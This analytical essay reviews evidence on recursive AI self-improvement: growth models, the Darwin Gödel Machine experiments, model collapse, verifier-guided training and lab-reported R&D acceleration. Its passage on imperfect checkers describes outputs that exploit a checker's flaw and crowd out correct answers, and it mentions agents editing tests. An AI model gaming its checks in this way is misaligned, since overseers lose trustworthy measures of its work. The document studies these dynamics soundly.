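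A bottleneck could slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a procedure becomes instantaneous but the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole procedure becomes only ten times as fast. But a limit on speed doesn't necessarily limit capability, which can still grow exponentially even if each generation takes some minimum time. Ord adds that even a simple tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

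Thorstad's objection from physical limits bears most directly on whether there is a final state. He notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles. Eth and Davidson agree that there are limits, but see no good reason for them to lie just above the human level. People were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and being first doesn't suggest that they are close to the best possible design. Both positions are compatible with a ceiling far above human ability.

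### Why a finite record can't settle the question

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example of Turing shows a high return at only one moment, and that the return might not last. Thorstad uses population growth as a cautionary example. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated past growth to an infinite population in 2026. The population is now about eight billion, and a 2019 United Nations projection has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

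The same problem affects measurements of AI. Suppose capability starts at 1 and either grows exponentially forever or follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling at 10^12, the estimated room for growth in software. After 20 doublings, the two curves differ by one part in a million. After 30, they differ by about 0.1 per cent. After 40, the S-shaped curve is at less than half the level of the exponential. No current test of AI is precise enough to tell the two apart during the first 30 doublings.

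Growth can also keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite, even if it may look as if it will. Ord shows that if capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next, 30 in the month after and so on, it roughly follows e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months, and this is finite at every date.

More generally, he argues that whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future of the process. Later growth can make up for a slow period, and fast growth can end. So a measured research return above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and a return below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is decisive. It would help more to know how the return is changing and how short the generation time can become. A plateau is equally ambiguous, because a stall and a fundamental limit would look the same in the data.

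### One trend on two scales

Even a complete record could look bounded on one scale and unbounded on another, as with Ord's two measures of reliability. One of them can reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose a system succeeds at 50 per cent of its tasks and improves by 10 percentage points a year. Its reliability rises in a straight line and reaches 100 per cent in year 5. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and then becomes infinite. The second series is singular growth, even though the system's success rate rose by the same ordinary amount each year.

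Ord compares this to the history of black holes. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the outer edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. No change of coordinates removed the infinity at the centre. An infinity in a model of AI may, like the one at the edge, come only from the choice of scale.

The choice of scale also affects Thorstad's remaining objection, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. And if intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise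 in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is natural. That weakens the objection but doesn't support the opposite view, and defenders of an explosion still need a scale on which the growth they predict would matter.

If a quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, its logarithm does too, so growth is singular whichever of the two is measured. But whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the choice of measure, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly.

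Jafari and colleagues choose a scale with a maximum as their standard. It measures how close a system's errors are to the lowest level any system could achieve. Since errors can't fall below that level, capability on this scale can't become infinite, whatever value of p the early data suggest.

The best-known measure of general progress, by contrast, could become infinite while a system's abilities remained limited. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes in half of its attempts. Ord points out that this resembles the time between failures. An infinite time horizon would show only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested. The system might still be less creative than a person or need far more data to learn something new, and other systems might do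 much harder work with less computing power.

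## What experiments with self-improving systems show

Growth models don't establish how quickly the returns to self-improvement diminish. Experiments now give some direct evidence, because language models can write code, including the code that runs them. In some experiments, the model's trained parameters don't change, and the system rewrites only its scaffold, the program of tools and instructions around the model. In others, the model retrains on its own output.

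### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its coding agents are language models that use tools to read, edit and run code. An agent's scaffold is also code, so the agent can edit it. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

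The system keeps an archive of working agents and repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children attempt 200 in all.
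5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

In step 1, an agent that solves a fraction a of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves 50 per cent and has four children has a weight of 0.1. One that solves only 40 per cent but has no children has a weight of 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to be the next parent.

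Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems reported in software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The agents had learned, for example, to replace a chosen passage instead of a whole file and to try again if their first attempt changed only the tests. The best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the strongest human-designed, open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. The human-designed agent solved 51 per cent of the same 200 tasks.

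The best score in the archive rises in steps, and it can hardly fall because the archive keeps old agents. In the winner's line of descent, however, two children scored below their parents, at rounds 4 and 56, and their descendants later beat all their ancestors. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both children.

### Separating the archive from self-modification

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

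| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the agents it produced still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, although the gains tapered off quickly. Self-modification therefore accounts for only 11 points of the full system's 30-point gain, and most of the improvement wasn't recursive. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so its ten-point advantage is larger than the usual variation between runs. The comparison on SWE-bench is less even, because the full run cost about $22,000 and the run without self-modification cost about $10,000.

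The run without an archive stalled. It gained 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, although the full system found much better programs for the same frozen model. Someone who saw only this run might have concluded that the model could do no better.

The second model in step 2 is given the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, so it could have leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, which suggests that some of its improvements apply beyond SWE-bench.

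It is less clear how well the improvements carry over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks and the starting agent solved 19 per cent. But when Zhang and colleagues moved the best Polyglot agent to either of these models, it beat the starting agent by little more than 1 percentage point. They read both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second barely supports this.

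The system can't change its model, its archive or its rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that gets better at the benchmark gets better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues' finding that benchmark scores can be misleading casts doubt on this assumption.

### Systems that can change more

Several successors try to remove these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates the value of an agent's line of descendants. Suppose one agent solves 50 per cent of tasks and its children solve 45 per cent, while another agent solves 40 per cent and its children solve 55 per cent. If both have the same number of children, the Darwin Gödel Machine favours the first agent, but the second may be the better ancestor. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task instead of between rounds.

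Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls them "fully open-ended". The term describes how much of themselves the systems may change. It is not evidence that they will improve forever, because a system that can edit all its own code may still fail to find a better version.

Zhang and colleagues explain in their paper on introspection that the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators along with its agents, in stages that keep the standard from shifting too quickly. This avoids testing agents on a benchmark they have already mastered. However, a higher score under a new evaluator may mean only that the new evaluator scores more leniently.

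### The stationarity dichotomy

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, September 2026) examines whether a system with a frozen model must eventually level off. It considers an agent that repeatedly revises its work, where the quality of the work lies between 0 and 1. If every round raises the quality, the total gain cannot exceed the distance from the starting point to 1. An agent that starts at 0.4 can therefore have at most 60 rounds that each add 0.01 or more, and its gains must shrink towards zero.

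Their "stationarity dichotomy" generalises this. "Stationarity" means that the set of changes the agent can reach stays the same. If the best quality the agent can reach is fixed, the gains shrink towards zero. If every round adds at least some fixed amount, quality eventually exceeds any given level.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions to apply this to a frozen model. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check changes it couldn't check before. The second is that each model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. Under these assumptions, a system with a frozen model eventually levels off, though its progress may speed up first. It has to change the model to pass the ceiling.

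The proofs are short, and the authors acknowledge that the difficulty lies in the assumptions. Assuming that quality has a maximum already guarantees that the total gain is finite. Without a maximum, the dichotomy leaves out a case. Gains that follow the harmonic series (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) eventually fall below any fixed positive amount, but their total still grows without bound.

The model's ceiling may also be much higher than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, envisage agents that rewrite training scripts and train new models. If a frozen model could write a program that trained a better model, and could then use that model, the frozen model's ceiling would include everything the better one could do. The ceiling would still exist, but it would be a poor measure of the frozen model's own ability.

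There is some evidence that the model matters, however. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang (2026) in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went. This approach beat more rigid methods when the model was strong but did worse when the model was only moderately capable.

Adding more agents doesn't necessarily improve the best result a system can reach. If the system picks the best of several agents' answers to a task, the result can be no better than the best answer any of them can reach. A majority vote can solve more tasks than any single agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. Suppose three agents attempt three tasks and each fails a different one. Each agent alone solves two tasks, but every task gets two correct votes out of three, so the group solves them all. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents from one family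 of models on 55 tasks. On 23 of those tasks, a majority of the agents failed, and every round included at least one task that none of them solved.

### Tests on coding tasks and real projects

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also gave coding agents up to four attempts at each of 55 problems from a smaller version of SWE-bench. They scored each attempt by the share of tests it passed and recorded how much each further attempt raised an agent's best score so far.

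| Model | Second attempt | Third attempt | Fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The gains shrank, as the theory predicts, but there are other possible reasons. Each agent stopped once it solved a problem, so solved problems counted as zero gains in the later averages. The remaining problems were also harder.

The choice of model mattered more than revision. Sonnet solved 85 to 89 per cent of the problems, and Haiku solved 44 to 49 per cent. A problem counted as solved if the solution passed at least 60 per cent of the tests. Telling an agent which tests it had failed made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably.

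The same researchers examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one saved set of changes, the amount of code changed fell as the session went on. The same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools. People often make large changes first and then polish them, whether or not they are near the limit of their ability, so the decline alone does not show that a system is approaching a fixed limit.

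### Why models can deteriorate on their own output

Retraining can change the model itself, but it brings a different danger, model collapse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a process in which each generation of models trains on data generated by earlier ones and gradually loses information about the original data. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues with the main early demonstration. Their work, published in final form in 2024, covered simple statistical models as well as language and image models. They found that the rarest parts of the original data disappeared first.

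Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. If it writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37 per cent chance that none mentions the disease. If none does, a successor that copied the sample's frequencies would never mention it, and neither would any later model.

The process ends when the model produces only one sentence. This is a fixed point, because a model trained only on copies of that sentence will keep producing it. The model reaches this state because the original variety happened to shrink to it, not because the state is best in any way.

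Collapse can be slow. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous one, the average chance that two outputs differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. That chance halves in about 693 generations with samples of 1,000, and in about 693,000 with samples of a million. Real models also make mistakes in learning, which can speed up the decline.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

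In these examples, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. The outcome can be quite different if the developers add the new output to the earlier data instead.

Suppose a model only has to estimate an average, such as the average height of a population. Its first estimate, from real measurements, has some sampling error. The model then generates the same number of artificial measurements around its estimate, and a successor learns from these alone. Each generation adds an independent error to the earlier ones, so after 100 rounds the typical error is about ten times as large as at the start.

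If each successor instead learns from the real measurements and every artificial set so far, the errors matter less and less. The first artificial set makes up half of the data when it arrives, the next makes up a third, and the one after that a quarter. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its typical error, grows in proportion to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...

This sum stays below 1.65, so the typical error never exceeds about 1.28 times its original size, even after infinitely many rounds.

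Keeping old data can therefore prevent unlimited drift, but here the estimate never becomes more accurate than the one from the real measurements alone. To do better, the system needs more measurements or some other information about its mistakes.

### Zenil's theorem

Zenil studies training in rounds on a mixture of fresh real data and the current model's output, where α is the share of fresh data in a round. He first considers an ideal model that can match any mixture exactly. If α stays constant and above zero, each round multiplies the discrepancy between the model and the real data by 1 − α. With 10 per cent fresh data, 35 per cent of the original discrepancy remains after ten rounds and about 1 per cent after 44.

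This process also leads to a final state, a fixed point at which the model reproduces the real data perfectly. That is a good result if the goal is imitation, but a model that perfectly imitates human writing will reproduce people's mistakes as well as their insights.

Zenil's main result concerns what happens when α falls towards zero. He argues that the model loses diversity and its picture of the world drifts, so it converges to a degenerate fixed point, a distorted and impoverished version of the real data. The drift follows from the equation

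m′ = (1 − α)m + αM + error,

where m is the model's current average on some measure, m′ is its next average, and M is the true one. Fresh data pull the model back towards the truth. If every round adds an error of the same typical size, 10 per cent fresh data keep the variance of the drift below about 5.3 times that of a single round's error. With 1 per cent, the limit is about 50 times. As α approaches zero, the only remaining limit is the range of values the model can produce.

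According to Zenil, several models that train on one another's output still degrade, because together they form a larger closed loop. They may lose diversity more slowly, but they reinforce any errors they share.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the share of fresh data goes to zero. Zenil calls this the autonomy requirement, reasoning that a self-improving system must eventually rely mostly on its own output. But a system that runs experiments can collect fresh data indefinitely without anyone's help. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that keep their old data, because it assumes that each round uses only fresh data and the latest model's output.

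Zenil supports his conclusion with the data-processing inequality, a standard result that processing data can't add information about their source. A model therefore can't learn anything new about the outside world by training on its own output. Like Mahoney's bound on self-rewriting programs, this doesn't limit how good a system can get at problems whose answers follow from information it already has.

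### How checking changes the outcome

The rules of chess determine who has won, so a program that plays against itself can reinforce the moves that led to victory and learn to avoid the others. AlphaZero learned this way and reached superhuman play in chess and Go without studying human games. It generated its own experience, but the results of the games served as an outside signal.

The same method works for mathematics and programming when a proof checker or tests can evaluate the answers. The model writes many solutions, the checker rejects some, and the model trains on the rest, so it learns from solutions that are better than its average. Zenil describes the effect of such a filter by multiplying each output's probability by its chance of selection and then rescaling the results.

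Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of problems correctly, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. After one round, 43 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, the share rises to 69 per cent in the next round, then to 87 and 95. Each round triples the odds that an answer is correct, even though the checker makes many mistakes.

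Zenil accepts that systems like AlphaZero can improve without outside data, but says they depend on a perfect source of truth, which doesn't exist for language, reasoning in general or the physical world. As the example shows, a checker doesn't have to be perfect if its errors are random. It matters more whether some type of wrong answer passes the checker more easily than the right answers do.

If 1 per cent of the model's original answers exploit a flaw in the checker and always pass, the share of correct answers still rises at first, from 20 per cent to about 91 per cent after six rounds. But correct answers pass only 90 per cent of the time, so the answers that exploit the flaw slowly replace them. After 29 rounds, fewer than half the answers are correct, although the checker accepts almost everything.

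*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a similar course in an actual training experiment, in which language models trained on their own code, with an automatic grader, improved and then collapsed. The collapse came late and suddenly, leaving no useful time to intervene once it had begun. The paper attributes it to the model adapting too closely to the task it was practising, which is not quite the same as exploiting a flaw in the grader. The pattern also appeared in a smaller model and in a single run with a different model family. The paper does not claim that every training method or task would produce it.

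Ordinary software tests can also give wrong results. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues first ran their scoring program on solutions known to be correct, 23 of 50 failed. The faults were in the scoring program, and the researchers fixed the main ones before the experiment. A model trained on the original scores would have learned to avoid many correct solutions.

Improvement tends to end quickly without outside feedback. In the introspection paper, Zhang and colleagues mention plateaus in self-correction and cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which models without such feedback often failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved over a much longer run, but it had test results to guide it.

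### What a survey of 1,250 papers found

Across the wider field, too, researchers have demonstrated more self-improvement where the signal guiding it is stronger. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, ranks these signals, with formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top and a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom.

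This is what one would expect if outside signals sustain improvement. But formal verifiers exist mainly for mathematics and code, where progress is also easiest to measure, so some of the difference may reflect how well researchers can detect improvement rather than how much occurs.

A weak signal can also change what improves. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation that tested nine models on seven language pairs. When the models revised their translations, fluency, style and terminology improved, but gains in faithfulness to the original were smaller and less consistent. The revisions made the text more like the revising model's usual writing and often left errors uncorrected.

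In their survey, Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the papers study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. People usually check the results, even when an automatic signal guides each step. Very few systems change both themselves and their standards of success without human review. They conclude that the need for outside information, the danger of collapse and the cost of computing still limit self-improvement wherever researchers have been able to measure it.

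The survey also notes that better verifiers can't solve the problem of choosing what is worth evaluating. A proof checker, for example, can't determine whether a theorem it confirms was worth proving. The survey mentions research systems that improve from one project to the next without accumulating any knowledge of how to do research.

The survey has its own gaps. One person classified the papers, and most are too recent for anyone to know whether their results will last. Chen and colleagues also point out that they can see only the work that leading laboratories choose to publish.

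### What "open-ended" means in these experiments

Chen and colleagues call self-improvement open-ended when a system changes its own standards and has no fixed outside reference. Such a system could still stop growing, because it could soon settle on a standard that it already satisfies. Growth can also continue without any change in standards. For example, a theorem prover could keep the same proof checker forever and never run out of theorems.

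Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed a definition of open-endedness that doesn't depend on who sets the standard in *Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). According to Zhang and colleagues' summary in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, a system is open-ended if it can produce a sequence of artefacts that an observer finds both novel and learnable. An artefact can be anything the system makes, such as a design, a proof or a program. Roughly, it is novel if the observer couldn't have predicted it from earlier artefacts, and learnable if studying those artefacts helps the observer make sense of it.

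A series of mathematical discoveries can be both novel and learnable, if each result surprises readers but is easier to understand after studying the earlier ones. A ticking clock is learnable but soon stops being novel, while a screen of random dots is always unpredictable but contains nothing to learn.

Under this definition, whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A person might find a game-playing program inventive for years, while an observer with a larger memory might recognise all its ideas within a day. The definition also doesn't require each artefact to be better than the last. A system that invented endless new board games, none more enjoyable than the others, could be open-ended without improving.

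### What short runs can and cannot show

Short experiments can show that self-modification is possible and compare ways of doing it, but they reveal much less about how it ends. On average, Haiku's second attempt at a problem added 0.097 to its score, its third 0.036 and its fourth 0.033. The third attempt's gain was therefore about 37% of the second's, while the fourth's was about 92% of the third's. If every later gain were 37% of the one before, all gains after the fourth attempt would add up to about 0.02, but at 92% they would add up to about 0.36. With only three measured gains, we can't tell which total is closer to the truth.

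Running the Darwin Gödel Machine for longer would be slow and expensive. Its 80 rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost $22,000. At the same rate, 1,000 rounds would take almost half a year and cost about $275,000. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep producing better agents.

Picking the best of many agents also tends to exaggerate progress, since the winner may have been lucky on the tasks it was tested on. On the part of Polyglot that guided the search, the best agent scored 24 percentage points higher than the starting agent. On the full benchmark, the gain was 16.5 points, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, which is almost a third less.

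Scores on a benchmark with a maximum must eventually plateau, even if the agents could still learn to do harder tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent with a perfect score can no longer become a parent, so the search would stop if every agent in the archive had a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks develop along with the agents, which would remove this particular limit.

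Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment, which they have not run, to find out whether a growing scaffold can delay a plateau. Researchers would keep the model and tasks fixed while giving agents progressively more freedom:

1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search for code.
4. It can write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

Every agent would complete every round, even after solving a task. The researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in many attempts. If better scaffolds let the model solve new tasks, that share should level off at a higher value with each added ability. Only an agent that writes its own tools should raise that value during a run. If the share is the same with every scaffold, these scaffolds don't let the model solve more tasks. If progress slows in the same way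 with every scaffold, as it did for the human programmers, the slowdown may be a normal part of revising one's work.

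## What AI laboratories have measured, and when they have paused

AI laboratories use their current models to help build the next ones. This is self-improvement on a far larger scale than in the experiments described so far, and human researchers still take part in the process. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from figures the companies publish about themselves.

### How much of the work AI does

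In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an "R&D Automation Index". According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

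The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. So Anthropic's product helped to grade itself, and a blind spot shared by the two models could affect both steps.

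The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may also overstate the change. A task counts towards the 26 per cent only once it reaches AL4, so if many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to it at once. The share of work done by AI also does not translate directly into speed. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would be only 1.35 times as fast.

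In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) adds that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

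Human attention is already scarce. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have begun building tools to monitor the agents instead. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a researcher's, and the ratio is weak evidence of how much research gets done. It does suggest why each added agent may contribute less than the last if a person still has to judge what they produce.

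### Two whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete research projects. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. Each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

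The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both graders rejected them without hesitation.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' first approaches, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

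An AI reviewer also warned the agents about many of the faults that the human graders later found, and in fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. The agents needed to start again, but they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A checker that rejects bad answers helps a system to improve only if the system sometimes produces a good one. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognises quality or simply rejects everything, because it had no good paper to assess.

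Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, repeated nearly all the same failures when it was run on one of the questions, which makes it less likely that the agent software caused them. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test them. They also point out that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of AI development needs open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, which agents already do well, these failures matter less for the speed of self-improvement.

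### How much faster progress has become

The most detailed outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR's researchers interviewed staff and saw results from unreleased models and internal data on training and computing power. The Argentine news report *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, from Diario Popular, gives the main figures. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3.

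METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this share is very uncertain. It concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that independent contributions by AI could soon matter more.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The index may overstate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI tends to improve fastest. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal. But the pace could rise again as AI takes over more of the research.

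In informal polls, some Anthropic employees thought the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Even if they were right, a person who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait as long for an experiment to finish or a colleague to approve the result. Measured progress is a better guide than these estimates because it accounts for time spent waiting.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also wrote that many of METR's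 conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Progress at twice the earlier speed isn't necessarily runaway growth, since even weak feedback speeds things up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the human workforce and computing power stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and their condition for it is close to Burtsev's threshold for runaway growth:

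research return × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The "index points" come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the quantities as follows:

- The research return is about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. (The factor 2.7 is the base of natural logarithms, which makes the formula simple.) Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points.
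- The extra research effort per point is almost unknown. For the product to exceed 1, it must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

They then roughly estimate the unknown quantity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

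At 9 per cent, each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about 47 per cent. If past trends hold, effort would have to roughly double to keep progress at the same percentage rate. The loop therefore helps, but growth would slow without more people or chips.

This calculation could easily be wrong. The survey figure is very probably too high, and making engineers faster at their tasks raises total research effort by less, because research also needs computing power. Both points strengthen the conclusion that the feedback is too weak. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first ten points, then from 1.5 to 4 times its original level over the last six. The average gain would still be 9 per cent a point, but the recent gain would be about 18 per cent a point, which is above the threshold.

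Cunningham and colleagues do think the feedback is getting stronger. They cite a test of research decisions in which a Claude model released in 2026 beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if the product rises above 1, the acceleration may be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If AI can improve only some of the computations that training requires, the rest become a bottleneck. Some parts of the process are also close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

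A shortage of computing power could have the same effect, because many past improvements in algorithms worked best in very large training runs. In an extreme model by Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals computing power (T) multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms (A), whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing without more computing power, so in this model research by AI alone would eventually stop increasing capability.

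In practice, companies buy more chips, partly with revenue from their models. The 15 per cent threshold leaves out this second feedback loop. This revenue could therefore accelerate AI progress even if the software loop stayed too weak to do so alone, though building data centres takes much longer than writing code.

### What the record says about levelling off

Scores on individual benchmarks often level off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce published research results from the original code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI (2026), reports that tests intended to be hard for years now stay hard for only months.

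These plateaus come from the tests, but saturation removes evidence when it would be most useful. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had reached their maximum by early 2026. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge whether its newest model could automate research.

Epoch's combined index avoids this problem by placing models and benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. When models master an easy benchmark, harder ones still separate them, and new ones can extend the scale, so the index has no top score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that after April 2024 the best score rose by about 15 points a year, almost twice the earlier rate. Epoch later estimated, using data up to September 2026, a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise over that period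 was roughly linear, with no sign of flattening.

The straight line doesn't show that AI is improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used in training runs multiplies by four to five each year, while algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 12 to 15 a year. At 6.5 points for every factor of 2.7, that predicts a rise of 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than Epoch observed. This isn't an independent test, because the 6.5-point figure comes from the same index. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the old rate, the rise would fall to about 7 points a year. A steady line on this scale therefore depends on inputs that multiply every year.

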